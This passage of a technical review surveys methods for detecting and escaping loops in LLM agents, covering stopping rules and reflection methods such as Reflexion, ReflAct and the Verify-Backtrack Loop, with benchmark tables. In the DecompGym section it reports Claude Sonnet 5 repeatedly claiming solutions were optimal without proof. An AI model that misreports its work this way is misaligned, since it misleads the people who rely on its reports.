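In a cycle of c different calls, the first call appears for the third time at step 2c + 1. A detector that looks for a third appearance within 20 calls therefore catches cycles of up to nine calls. It would catch the six-command loop from the household game at the thirteenth command, but an agent limited to seven steps would reach its limit first.

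A detector could also flag similar calls to catch reworded queries. In *DeLoop*, Chen and colleagues counted calls to the same tool that had slightly different arguments or returned the same result as an earlier call. With its full history, Qwen3-8B made such calls in 76% of tasks, and they were more common in the tasks it solved than in those it failed. A detector that treated them all as loops would interrupt many successful runs.

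A loop detector can also flag useful polling, because the agent repeats an identical call. Comparing results as well as calls helps if the result changes. In the same study, about 30% of Qwen3-8B's repeated calls returned something new when the harness summarised older steps, and a detector that compared only calls would have flagged those too. Comparing results doesn't help when an unfinished build keeps returning the same status, so the harness needs an exception for status checks. The coding agent's harness offers a choice between allowing the flagged call once and breaking the loop with a message to the model.

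### What to do after detecting a loop

Chen and colleagues compared several responses on 300 tasks from CodeGym, where agents solve coding problems by calling tools. All used Qwen3-8B with summarised histories:

| Response to repetition | Success | Steps per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 15.00 | 23,900 |
| Refuse the repeated call and return its earlier result | 25.3% | 14.71 | 24,900 |
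| Remind the model that it is stuck | 23.7% | 14.85 | 23,200 |
| End the run | 21.7% | 13.08 | 21,600 |

When the harness refused repeated calls, the share of runs that executed a loop fell from 57.3% to 5.7%. But the model still proposed a repeated call in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without refusals. Refusing calls saved no tokens, because the model had to write each call before the harness could refuse it. This method is useful when a repeated call would be expensive or harmful, such as sending an email twice, but it didn't help this agent choose a better action.

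Ending the run saved 13% of the steps, and success fell by 3.4 points. With 300 tasks, a drop of that size could be chance, but it could also have happened because some of the stuck agents would have recovered.

Lee and Choi instead had the harness pick a different action. Their detector looks for repeated actions and for cycles of two to four actions. The model then checks whether it is stuck, which is meant to protect legitimate repetition. If it is stuck, the harness samples four next actions, discards those that match the loop and runs one of the others. In one run, an agent kept pressing Ctrl+V although the clipboard was empty, and one of the sampled alternatives was to type the web address directly.

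Used alone, the first check reduced loops but increased false completions, in which the agent stops too soon. Lee and Choi therefore added a second check. When the agent proposes to finish, the harness samples four more actions and accepts the decision only if all four are also to finish.

With both checks, the success rate of Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B rose from 35.3% to 38.8%, and each task took about 10% longer. Runs that reached the 50-step limit fell from 135 to 117, but false completions still rose from 97 to 105.

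OpenCUA-7B rarely looped, so it was tested with only the check on finishing. At a limit of 100 steps, its success rate was 26.1% without the check and 30.6% with it. False completions fell from 241 to 172, but the number of runs that reached the limit rose from 19 to 65. Agreement between samples is weak evidence that a task is complete, because the samples all come from the same model and can make the same mistake.

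### Focused ReAct and the 530% gain

In 2024, Li and colleagues proposed Focused ReAct, a simpler way to handle loops in question answering. It restates the original question at every step. If the agent repeats an action, the harness prompts it to give a final answer using what it has found.

One test question asked which 1917 community the architect Howard Van Doren Shaw designed. The ordinary ReAct agent searched for Marktown twice, and its run failed. The Focused ReAct agent correctly answered "Marktown".

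| Model | Correct answers with ReAct | Correct answers with Focused ReAct | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3 of 150 (2.0%) | 19 of 150 (12.6%) | 530% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 of 150 (14.0%) | 35 of 150 (23.3%) | 66% |
| Phi-3.5-mini 3.8B | 33 of 150 (22.0%) | 39 of 150 (26.0%) | 18% |

Gemma's 530% gain is its increase of 10.6 points divided by its starting score of 2.0%. The test used only 150 HotpotQA questions, so the increase is about 16 more correct answers. If Gemma had started at 22%, as Phi-3.5-mini did, the same increase would have been a relative gain of 48%. After the improvement, Gemma still got about seven in eight questions wrong.

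Phi-3.5-mini answered only six more questions correctly, which could be due to chance. Time per question fell by 34% for Gemma but by only 3–4% for the other two models. Li and colleagues always tested the two changes together, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the forced answer.

Forcing an answer assumes the agent has enough information by the time it repeats itself. That was true for Marktown, but an agent that repeats a failed search may have found nothing. HotpotQA scores don't reflect this risk because the scoring doesn't penalise wrong answers.

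### HALT: checking the evidence for each part of the question

Repetition is only indirect evidence that an agent should stop. Roh and Han (2026), in *HALT*, check instead whether the search results cover everything the question requires. The method has four steps:

1. Before the search, the system lists the claims that the answer depends on, one for each hop of the question.
2. After each search, a second model, the verifier, compares every claim with each new sentence and labels the pair as a match, a partial match or no match.
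3. The system keeps the best label that each claim has received so far.
4. It ends the search as soon as every claim has a match.

The question about the Colorado orogeny would involve two claims, one about the area that the eastern sector extends into and one about that area's elevation. A sentence about the High Plains could match the first claim, but the agent would keep searching until another sentence gave the elevation. When Roh and Han tried stopping after any single match, the agent stopped after the first search on 77% of HotpotQA questions.

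The verifier is a version of Qwen2.5-3B trained on 9,626 examples. Roh and Han built these automatically from HotpotQA, which marks the sentences that support each answer. Training the verifier therefore requires annotated evidence, but the search agent needs no training.

Some of the claims were based on the test sets' own annotations, which wouldn't exist for a user's question. For a more realistic test, Qwen2.5-3B wrote claims from the question alone.

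Roh and Han tested HALT on up to 1,000 questions from each of three test sets, all of which require several hops. The agent split each question into smaller ones and could search up to eight times in a small collection that always contained the evidence. This table compares the 3B agent's full runs with runs that HALT ended:

| Test set | Searches, full run | Searches, annotated claims | Accuracy, annotated claims | Searches saved, generated claims |
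|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 5.71 | 3.15 (−45%) | 30.6% → 29.7% | 18% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 5.52 | 3.46 (−37%) | 18.4% → 19.9% | 17% |
| MuSiQue | 5.56 | 4.47 (−20%) | 8.3% → 8.6% | 2% |

They counted accuracy as preserved if they could rule out a loss of two points or more. All three tests with generated claims met this standard. The HotpotQA test with annotated claims did not, because the 95% interval for its change in accuracy ran from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 0.8. One separate model wrote the answers in every condition, so these scores measure the evidence the agent gathered rather than its own answers.

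On 100 HotpotQA questions, the average time fell from 47.4 seconds to 40.6 with generated claims and 30.9 with annotated ones. Total token use rose because the verifier processes so many pairs of claims and sentences, but it can process them in parallel, which is much faster than having the agent write another query.

The verifier did respond to the content of the evidence. When Roh and Han gave it the claims from a different question, it ended 19.6% of HotpotQA runs, down from 67.6%. Shuffling the words in the retrieved sentences reduced the share to 7.7%.

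The savings almost disappeared when the agent had to search all of Wikipedia. Even with annotated claims, HALT ended only 6.4% of HotpotQA runs and saved 4% of searches. The agent found the right evidence much less often, so there was usually no good point at which to stop. Accuracy was 39.1% in the runs that HALT ended, compared with 10.9% overall, so a full set of matches still indicated that an answer was more likely to be correct.

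### A larger agent that stopped too soon

Roh and Han also applied the verifier, without further training, to an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B. With annotated claims, the verifier cut searches by only 6–9% and preserved accuracy on all three test sets. This agent nearly always stopped by itself, so it made few unnecessary searches.

On 51% of HotpotQA questions, 64% of 2WikiMultihopQA questions and 79% of MuSiQue questions, it stopped before the verifier had found a match for every claim. These percentages are not direct counts of premature stops, because the verifier can overlook evidence and the search tool can fail to return it.

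To find out whether more searching would help, Roh and Han made the agent continue on the flagged questions until it had found a match for every claim or used all eight searches. On HotpotQA, accuracy on these questions rose from 16.2% to 32.3%. The agent matched every claim in 57% of the flagged runs. Accuracy rose by 26.2 points in those runs and by only 2.7 points in the rest. At least 29% of all HotpotQA runs therefore stopped when the agent could still have found evidence that the verifier would accept.

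Accuracy over all questions rose by 8.2 points on HotpotQA, 2.7 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 4.3 on MuSiQue. Generated claims worked nearly as well, with gains of 7.1, 2.8 and 3.6 points. Always using all eight searches on the flagged HotpotQA questions gave 31.1% accuracy, close to the 32.3% with HALT, so the verifier's main advantage was that it used fewer searches.

HALT fixes its list of claims before the search begins. If the list omits something, the agent can stop too soon, and if the list includes a claim that no source supports, the agent will search until it reaches the limit.

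### Training on pairs of similar cases

A model can also learn to decide for itself when to stop. Ordinary training on examples of good stops can teach it to rely on the wrong cues. The simulated doctor, for example, became more likely to stop simply because a conversation was long. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues designed CaRT, which trains models on pairs of nearly identical conversations, one where the model should stop and one where it should continue.

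Each pair of training examples was built from a question to the patient whose answer raised the chance of a correct diagnosis by at least 50%. The conversation ending with that answer was an example of when to stop. The example of when to continue was the same conversation with only the last question and answer replaced by a less informative exchange, so that the chance of a correct diagnosis fell below 30%. The two conversations had the same length and almost the same content, so the model had to learn which information made the difference. GPT-4o wrote an explanation for each decision.

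On a set of unseen pairs of this kind, Qwen2.5-3B chose correctly 56.7% of the time before training, slightly better than guessing. Training on pairs raised this to 84.9%, but adding the explanations reduced it to 66.3%. Liu and colleagues argue that explanations still help the model generalise, because a simple classifier could identify the right decision from the model's internal activity more accurately after training with explanations. However, they tested this on only about 31 conversations.

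In full conversations, CaRT led to more correct diagnoses than always stopping after a fixed number of questions equal to CaRT's average. Its advantage was smaller on skin conditions, which were not part of its training. On those, the untrained model and the one with ordinary training both did worse than stopping after a fixed number of questions. On competition mathematics, CaRT improved accuracy and shortened the reasoning. Further training with reinforcement learning made the conversations longer again.

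CaRT needs the correct answer during training because it estimates the chance of success at each point by having another model attempt the diagnosis and comparing that model's answer with the correct one. After training, the CaRT model decides when to stop without access to the correct answer.

### Stopping after several low-value results

Xiong, Gungordu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning*, train search agents with a score for each result:

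U = ρ × novelty + (1 − ρ) × effectiveness

Novelty measures how much the result adds to what the agent already has, effectiveness measures how much it helps with the task, and ρ sets the balance between them. If the score stays below a threshold for m searches in a row, the system tells the agent to stop searching.

Suppose m is 3 and the threshold is 0.3. An agent with scores of 0.8, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.1 receives the message after its fourth search. If the third score were 0.5, the count would restart. The rule resembles the one Zhang and colleagues enforced after five useless results, but it uses graded scores and applies only during training. The messages become rarer as training goes on.

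If the agent tries to stop while its recent results are still valuable, a second message tells it to search once more. In the main version, the system sends this message only if the model is not yet confident in the correct answer, so the system needs the answer key. Xiong and colleagues also describe variants that don't need the key to send the message, but the training reward still depends on the correct answer.

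Across seven test sets, the trained 7B agent scored on average 9.4 points higher than a version of Search-R1 that started from the same kind of model, and 4.7 points higher than another, higher-scoring version. The stop and continue messages account for only part of the improvement, because the system also taught agents to read a short extract before opening a full passage. When the researchers removed the two messages from the 3B agent's training, its average fell from 41.1% to 38.0%.

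The method improved accuracy, though the agents searched more overall as training progressed. Some low-value searches may have disappeared, but others replaced them.

### Training on an agent's own loops

Chen and colleagues trained a model to leave its own loops using only the calls and results in the agent's runs, so their method requires no correct answers. Over 80% of the training examples came from runs that failed.

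On many tasks, the trained Qwen3-8B gave up sooner without lowering its success rate. On 164 of the 300 CodeGym tasks, it answered after an average of four steps or fewer. The trained and untrained agents both succeeded in 30.1% of runs on these tasks, but the trained agent took 2.7 steps on average, compared with 13.0 for the untrained agent.

The training also removed some useful repetition. Calls that repeated an earlier result fell from 24.9% of steps to 2.5%, while repeated calls that returned something new fell from 10.6% to 5.8%. When trained with a higher learning rate, the agent looped in only 0.7% of runs, but it took just 1.6 steps on average and its success rate fell to 19.3%.

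### Falling entropy as an early warning

All the detectors so far need at least one repeated action. Duan, Shieh and colleagues, in *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, look for signs of trouble before the first repetition. They measure entropy, which describes how evenly a model spreads its probability over its options:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Duan and colleagues found that the entropy of an agent's actions declined gradually, starting tens to hundreds of turns before a loop. Entropy falls as one option becomes much more likely than the others. For example, four options with probabilities of 64%, 20%, 14% and 2% have an entropy of about 1.4 bits, but if the first rises to 96% and the others share the rest, the entropy falls to about 0.3 bits. The team's monitor compares an agent's recent actions with those from runs without loops and warns when a statistical test finds a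 clear difference.

They tried two responses, a higher temperature and a summary of the agent's history:

| Model | Runs with a loop | With adaptive temperature | With summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-8B-SFT | 26.7% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 13.7% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

Raising the temperature prevented more loops than summarisation, but summarisation better preserved the accuracy of strong models. Neither method prevented most loops. Low entropy can also mean that a model is rightly confident, and raising the temperature then could make it abandon a correct plan.

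Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the timing of these responses matters. Routine summarisation roughly doubled the share of Qwen3-8B's runs with a loop, and a constant temperature of 0.7 raised it further, to 63.3%. The models and tasks were different, but neither response is a safe default. The temperature result also counts against the suspicion in the ReAct paper that greedy decoding causes loops, at least for this agent.

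### Accuracy lost for each step saved

A rough way to compare remedies is to divide the accuracy each one loses by the steps it saves. The table includes FLARE, which Roh and Han tested for comparison. FLARE is an older method that searches only when the model is unsure of what it is writing. The first and last rows are for Qwen3-8B on CodeGym, and the middle two are for 3B agents on HotpotQA.

| Remedy | Steps or searches saved per task | Change in accuracy | Points lost per step saved |
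|---|---|---|---|
| Ending stuck runs | 1.9 | −3.4 points | 1.8 |
| FLARE | 4.5 | −6.3 points | 1.4 |
| HALT with annotated claims | 2.6 | −0.9 points | 0.4 |
| Training on the agent's own loops | 10.3 | +0.8 points | None |

All four remedies are worth using if avoiding one search justifies losing as much as 5 points of accuracy, as in the earlier theoretical example, but only the last two are if it justifies losing 1 point. The tasks differ, and the small changes in accuracy could be due to chance, so the order of the remedies is more informative than the exact rates.

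An agent that stops too soon can do better by taking more steps. The 7B agent gained 7.1 points on HotpotQA by searching more on the questions that HALT had flagged with generated claims. A lower step limit would not have helped those runs, because the agent had already ended them itself.

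## Tests of Reflexion and other reflection methods

Ending a stuck run saves steps but leaves the task unsolved. Reflexion also ends the run, but then has a language model write an analysis of what went wrong and restarts the agent with that analysis in its prompt. The agent may succeed on another attempt even without the analysis, so the main question in later tests has been how much the analysis adds.

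### How Reflexion works

Shinn and colleagues released their paper in early 2023 and presented a heavily revised version at the NeurIPS conference later that year. The final version divides the system into three parts. The actor is the agent that attempts the task, usually in the ReAct format. The evaluator decides whether the attempt succeeded, for example by checking the answer key or running software tests. The self-reflection model is a language model that reads the failed attempt and the verdict, then writes a short lesson.

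The harness stores the lesson, resets the environment and gives the actor the same task again. Each attempt is called a trial. The memory is limited to between one and three lessons, because more could exceed the amount of text the model can read. The model's parameters never change, so the stored lessons contain everything the agent learns.

In ALFWorld, the harness also decides when a trial has gone on too long. The first version gives the trigger as a function h, which the harness computes after every action:

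h = 1 if repeat(a₀, o₀, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁) > Ω, or if t > ε; otherwise h = 0

Here "repeat" counts the cycles of actions that keep producing the same observations, t is the number of actions so far, and Ω and ε are limits that the developers choose. When h equals 1, the trial ends. The final version sets Ω to 3 and ε to 30, so a trial ends if the agent takes the same action and gets the same response more than three times, or takes more than 30 actions.

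The first version calls the two kinds of failure "hallucination" and "inefficient planning". A run counts as hallucination if the agent takes the same action twice in a row and gets the same observation. The labels record which limit a run broke, which may differ from what went wrong. For example, an agent with a hopeless plan counts as hallucinating if it repeats itself before its thirtieth action.

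### One failure, its reflection and the retry

In an ALFWorld run that Shinn and colleagues published, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It checked two drawers, then went to desk 1, which held a mug and a lamp. It took the mug and planned to search for a lamp, although it had just seen one. It tried to go to desk 1, where it already was, and nothing happened. It then went to desk 2, which had no lamp, wrote that it had found one, and twice entered the command to use it. Nothing happened either time, and the trial ended.

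In its reflection, the model wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. It noted that the lamp was on desk 1 and planned to go there first. In the second trial, the agent went to desk 1, took the mug and switched on the lamp, which completed the task in three actions.

The retry succeeded even though the diagnosis was wrong. The agent took the mug first in both trials, so the order had not caused the failure. The useful part of the reflection was the location of the lamp.

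Even that part may not have come from the failed run. The prompt for the self-reflection model contains two examples, one of which is about looking at a bowl under a desk lamp in a room with exactly the same furniture. The reflection in that example matches the one about the mug almost word for word, including the mistaken advice about the order and the lamp's place on desk 1. In the other example, an agent examines the same stove burner four times, followed by a reflection in which the agent identifies the loop and resolves to try a different action next time.

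The first version's HotpotQA example has a similar problem. The agent had to identify an actor who had starred in the film *Grown-Ups* and name the role in the comedy *'Allo 'Allo!* for which he was best known. It found the film's cast, which included Sam Kelly, but then looked up the comedy's lead actor, Gorden Kaye, and gave Kaye's role. The published reflection recommends searching for Gorden Kaye, which the agent had already done. In the retry, the agent searched for Sam Kelly instead and answered correctly.

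The two examples show that a success after a reflection is weak evidence that the reflection was right. Because the examples were selected, we can't use them to estimate how often reflections are wrong.

### The published results

For ALFWorld, Shinn and colleagues compared Reflexion with an agent that used the same trigger and the same restarts but wrote no reflections:

| Method | Tasks solved, out of 134 |
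|---|---|
| One trial | 63% |
| Repeated trials without reflections | 75% |
| Repeated trials with reflections | 97% |

With reflections, the agent solved 130 of the 134 tasks over 12 trials. Without them, it stopped improving after about six trials, and its hallucination rate levelled off at 22%. Under the trigger's definition, hallucination meant repetition, so roughly one task in five still ended in a loop. The four tasks that Reflexion never solved also ended in repetition.

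On 100 HotpotQA questions, the agent without reflections answered 34% correctly in its first trial and got no more right in six retries. The Reflexion agent started at 32% and improved with every trial. The first version of the Reflexion paper gives the agent's final score as 51% in the abstract and introduction but 54% in the results.

These gains provide little evidence about loops within a run, because the harness did not use the trigger on HotpotQA. The agent instead reflected whenever its answer was wrong.

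The final version of the Reflexion paper adds a test of the reflection itself. The agent received the passages it needed, so it didn't have to search. One version of the agent saw only its previous attempt, and another also saw a written reflection on that attempt. Adding the reflection raised accuracy by 8 percentage points, or about eight questions out of 100. This is the fairest comparison in the paper, but a difference of eight questions could be due to chance.

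The paper also reports a failure on WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent must find and buy a product that fits a request. After four trials on 100 requests, the success rate had risen from 33% to 35% with reflections and from 33% to 34% without them. Shinn and colleagues stopped the experiment because the reflections weren't helpful. They suggest that success depended more on the shop's search engine than on the agent's plan.

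### Four changes at once

Compared with a single ReAct run, Reflexion adds loop detection, a restart, outside feedback and a written reflection. Any of these could improve the score.

The effect of loop detection can't be isolated from the published results, because both agents that repeated trials in ALFWorld used it. It directly saves steps by ending a trial early. It may also end some trials that would have succeeded, because even an expert can need more than 50 steps for an ALFWorld task and the trigger allows only 30.

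A restart removes the repetitive text from the agent's context, which could help by itself. Pipis and colleagues found that a model escaped a loop after they removed most of the repeated text. A short lesson also puts less of the failed run back into the context than a full record would, so a small model has less to copy.

Restarts also raise the score through repetition alone, because success is cumulative: a task counts as solved if any trial solves it. Suppose an agent answers 34 of 100 questions in its first trial, and each retry has a 5% chance of solving any question that remains. After six retries, its score would be

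100 − 66 × 0.95⁶ ≈ 51.5

This is close to Reflexion's final score, even though the hypothetical agent learns nothing. Chance can't fully explain the published difference, since the agent without reflections had the same number of retries and did not improve. But this lack of improvement is surprising, because the paper's final version reports that failed questions stayed unsolved even at a temperature of 0.7.

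The outside feedback on HotpotQA is especially valuable because it comes from the answer key, which an agent working for a user does not have. With the key, the agent learns when its last answer was wrong and does not go on to change correct answers. Suppose an agent has answered 34 of 100 questions correctly. If it reconsiders all 100, corrects five wrong answers and spoils five right ones, its score stays at 34. If it uses the key to retry only the wrong ones and corrects the same five, its score rises to 39.

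In ALFWorld, the feedback is less artificial because the game always reports when a task is complete. However, few real environments can be reset 12 times. An agent that has sent an email or paid a bill can't start again from the same state.

### Reflexion against plain retries

Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *VRL-Bench*, separated the reflection from the restart. Every method started from the same failed first trial and had up to six trials in total. The control was a plain retry, in which the agent started again with no memory of its failures. They tested three models on WebShop and on MiniWoB, a collection of small tasks on web pages:

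| Model | MiniWoB, plain retry | MiniWoB, Reflexion | WebShop, plain retry | WebShop, Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 88.9% | 45% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5% | 85.9% | 39% | 55% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5% | 81.2% | 50% | 46% |

Reflexion scored higher in four of the six cases and lower in two. Only the 16-point gain for GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop (95% interval 8 to 25 points) is clearly larger than chance would explain. This gain shows that reflection can work on WebShop, where the original experiment failed.

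Bai and colleagues also ran GPT-4o-mini on the two original task sets. On HotpotQA, 36% of answers were correct after the first trial. After five trials, 50% were correct with plain retries and 49% with reflections. Plain retries therefore corrected 14 of the 64 questions failed at first, or about 6% of the remaining failures per retry. On ALFWorld, six trials gave 74.6% with plain retries and 76.1% with reflections, a difference of two tasks.

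These results show that the original gains don't carry over reliably to other models. They also make the original HotpotQA baseline, which solved none of its failed questions on retry, look unusually weak. They don't prove that the original gains were false, because the models differ from those of 2023.

Reflection made the agent less likely to repeat a failed attempt, but most changed attempts failed too. On ALFWorld, an estimated 10.9% of retries exactly repeated a failed sequence of actions when the agent saw its reflections, compared with 37.6% when it didn't. On HotpotQA, the figures were 4.9% and 20.0%. None of the 461 exact repeats succeeded. Changed attempts failed 81% of the time on ALFWorld and 94% of the time on HotpotQA.

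A reflection can also make the agent persist with a wrong approach. In one WebShop case, the Reflexion agent failed all six trials, while an agent using plain retries chose a different product and succeeded on its second trial. On ALFWorld, the agent solved 15 tasks only with reflections and 13 only with plain retries.

This suggests combining reflection with plain retries. When the harness hid the reflections from a random quarter of ALFWorld retries, success rose to 81.3%. That final score could still be due to chance, but the average over all six trials was 7.1 points higher than with plain retries (95% interval 0.9 to 13.3). Bai and colleagues then built a scheduler that uses a language model to list possible strategies and divide the remaining trials among them. It beat plain retries in all six cases in the table, by 1.6 to 17 points, although both gains for GLM-4.7-FlashX could be due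 to chance.

*Illusions of reflection* (2025) found a similar result outside agent tasks. Eight models attempted an open-ended task twice, and their average pass rate was about 22 percentage points higher on the second attempt. Asking the model to explain its mistake gave the largest average gain. Simply asking it to retry worked about as well as two other kinds of reflection. Reasoning models showed no advantage.

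### Whether models can correct themselves without feedback

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) set off a debate by concluding that models of the time struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback. It recommends using such feedback where it exists, including search engines, calculators and the results of running code. It also calls for comparing self-correction with self-consistency, the majority vote used in ReAct when a run had no answer, because a vote may make equally good use of the extra computation.

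One reason for the difficulty is that a model has to find a mistake before it can fix it. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) reports that a model that fails to find an error may still correct it when given the location. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024), which reviews this research, adds that unaided corrections often made answers worse. Agents also had trouble finding mistakes, noticing them without an error message in only about one run in seven.

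In response, *Large Language Models Can Self-Correct with Key Condition Verification* (2024) proposed a method that removes a key fact from the question, supplies the model's answer and asks the model to recover the fact. For example, suppose a question says that three boxes hold four apples each, and the model answers that there are 12 apples. The check asks how many apples each box holds if three boxes hold 12 in total. If the model says four, the original answer is probably right. Otherwise, the model tries again.

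This works because the question contains enough information to test the answer. The problems averaged 52 words and mostly had a number or a name as the answer. The check would help less with missing information, the main difficulty for a search agent. An agent that hasn't found the elevation of the High Plains can't get it by rereading the question.

The two positions are therefore compatible. A model can correct itself when it has a reliable check, but rereading its own work often doesn't provide one.

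The final version of the Reflexion paper reports a test of GPT-4 on 50 hard programming problems. GPT-4 solved 60% of them without Reflexion and 68% when it wrote tests, ran them and reflected on the results. When it reflected without running tests, it solved only 52%, because it couldn't tell whether its code was already correct and sometimes made it worse. When it ran tests without reflecting, it solved 60%. Each 8-point difference is only four problems, but the pattern suggests that reflection and feedback work best together.

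### Feedback that identifies the mistake

The quality of the feedback also matters. *DecompGym* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 recent models to write programs for large optimisation problems, such as choosing where to open warehouses. Each program had to use a particular method, finish within a minute and come within 1% of the best known result. A language model also read the code to check that it followed the instructions.

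The first attempt failed in 119 of 972 cases. For each failure, the researchers compared two ways to retry. In one, the agent started again from the original task. In the other, the same model first diagnosed the failure, and the agent received this diagnosis as advice, along with its earlier code.

| Attempts allowed | Recovered by starting again | Recovered with reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67 of 119 | 94 of 119 |
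| 10 | 110 of 119 | 117 of 119 |

Reflection produced a solution sooner, but plain retries nearly caught up. The advantage was greatest when the feedback identified the mistake. After the judge rejected a program's method and explained why, the next attempt with reflection succeeded in 41 of 44 cases, compared with 25 of 64 when the feedback was only that the result had to improve.

Much of the early lead came from Claude Sonnet 5, which often claimed that a solution was optimal without proving it. On one problem about cutting stock material into pieces, it made the same unsupported claim in all ten independent attempts. When given the judge's explanation, it corrected the claim on its second attempt. If such claims didn't count as failures, the lead after two attempts would shrink from 27 cases to 8.

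Cheng and colleagues didn't test the judge's explanation, the old code and the written advice separately. The explanation may account for most of the gain, in which case showing the agent only the explanation would work almost as well. For a looping agent, the equivalent explanation would be a message such as "this file does not exist" instead of "the task failed".

### Reflection at every step

In Reflexion, the agent reflects only after a trial has failed. *ReflAct* has the agent reflect before each action, within a single run. The agent describes its current state in relation to the goal, rather than writing what to do next as a ReAct agent does.

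In one of the paper's examples, an agent had to put a clean bar of soap on a countertop. It took a soap bottle from a cabinet by mistake, put it back and then kept trying to return to the same cabinet. From the same point, reflecting on the state and goal led it to search somewhere else instead.

| Model | ReAct, ALFWorld | ReflAct, ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1% | 60.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 53.0% | 66.4% |
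| Llama-3.1-70B | 81.3% | 83.6% |
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 93.3% |

ReflAct also did better than ReAct combined with Reflexion. The gain apparently depends on connecting the agent's state to its goal, since Llama-3.1-8B solved only 21% to 30% of the tasks when it wrote just its state, just its goal, or both without connecting them. But the prompt's worked example changed along with the instruction, and ReAct agents can be very sensitive to their examples, so the new example may explain some of the gain.

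A later comparison shows that ReflAct can also make results worse. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Verify-Backtrack Loop*, tested it with three models on four task sets. It beat ReAct in nine of the 12 combinations and did worse in the three on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as a phone or a payment service. On the harder AppWorld tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2's success rate fell from 56.1% with ReAct to 48.7% with ReflAct. The researchers suggest that a reflection can be fluent and still support an action that works against the goal.

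A result in the ReflAct paper could explain this. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote a thought before acting, the average entropy of its next action fell from 1.23 to 0.30, so the thought largely determined the action. A correct reflection therefore makes the right action more likely, but after a mistaken one the agent will probably take the wrong action.

### Verifying and backtracking

In ReflAct, a reflection is free text that the agent may or may not act on. The Verify-Backtrack Loop turns the model's judgments into changes to a list of goals that the harness keeps. The whole task is at the bottom of the list and the current goal is at the top. The method works in four steps:

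1. When a goal becomes active, an action fails or the situation changes, the model checks whether the current goal serves the task and whether it is possible yet.
2. If something is missing, the harness adds it as a new goal on top. If the current goal doesn't serve the task, the harness removes it and returns to the one below.
3. After two failures in a row on the same goal, the model diagnoses the cause as a missing requirement, a bad plan, a temporary fault or a dead end.
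4. The harness then adds a goal, retries or returns to the previous goal, depending on the diagnosis.

Limits on retries, additions and returns prevent the method from looping. Backtracking changes only the plan, so an email or a payment stays sent.

In one AppWorld task, the agent had to settle the costs of a dinner through a payment app. The app rejected the first call because the agent hadn't logged in. The ReAct agent alternated between unauthorised calls, badly formatted logins and searches of the documentation until it ran out of steps. With the new method, the model identified the missing login after the first error, and the harness made logging in the next goal. This agent passed all ten of the task's tests, while ReAct passed one and ReflAct passed four.

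The last two columns show what happened when Liu and colleagues removed one part of the method:

| Model and tasks | ReAct | ReflAct | Full method | No checks (step 1) | No diagnosis (step 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 81.3% | 86.6% | 87.3% | 76.1% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, harder AppWorld | 8.6% | 13.2% | 30.7% | 28.1% | 28.5% |
| GPT-4o, ALFWorld | 85.1% | 93.3% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 82.8% |
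| GPT-4o, harder AppWorld | 30.2% | 28.5% | 31.7% | 29.5% | 26.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ALFWorld | 84.3% | 86.6% | 94.8% | 87.3% | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, harder AppWorld | 56.1% | 48.7% | 60.0% | 52.5% | 51.6% |

The full method did best in every combination, though sometimes by very little. For Qwen3.5-9B on ALFWorld, it solved one more task than ReflAct. With either part missing, the agent often did worse than plain ReAct. Without diagnosis, for example, it could keep working on a goal that looked sensible and achievable but belonged to a bad plan.

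This is good evidence that a single run can improve without a restart or an answer key. The agent still received outside feedback from error messages and other observations, so the method is likely to help less when a tool fails silently.

### How much depends on the model

Reflection requires a model that can write a useful lesson and follow it. *R³L* (2026), which trains models to reflect and retry, reports that in most of its setups, retrying brought almost no gain at the start of training.

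Training can improve both acting and reflecting. In *Improving Retrospective Language Agents via Joint Policy Gradient Optimization*, Feng, Lan and colleagues (2025) trained one model to act and another to reflect. Without training, Reflexion with Llama-7B raised ALFWorld success from 9% in the first trial to 22% by the last. After training, the agent solved 83% of tasks in the first trial and 97% by the last. Reflection added about the same number of percentage points in both cases, so most of the improvement came from a better first attempt.

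Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025) compared five reasoning models with three others on nine kinds of task in *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios*. The better reasoning models usually neared their best score after one or two rounds of reflection, while the others often needed four or five. The researchers write that reasoning models gained less from Reflexion, but in their tables these models' average gain was at least as large as that of the other models. Neither this study nor the one by Feng and colleagues included retries without reflection, so their gains combine the effects of reflecting and trying again.

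### When reflection adds repetition or computation

The model has to write each reflection and then read it in later attempts, which uses extra tokens. Among the 11 models with comparable token counts in *DecompGym*, reflection increased token use for every model that needed a retry. Claude Sonnet 5 used 27% more tokens per problem with reflection, although it finished sooner because it needed fewer attempts.

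The Verify-Backtrack Loop shows how the balance depends on the task. These figures are for Qwen3.5-9B:

| Tasks | Tokens per task, ReAct | Tokens per task, full method | Tokens per solved task, ReAct | Tokens per solved task, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder AppWorld | 223,000 | 449,000 | 2.6 million | 1.5 million |
| ALFWorld | 63,000 | 67,000 | 78,000 | 77,000 |
| ScienceWorld | 67,000 | 163,000 | 201,000 | 343,000 |

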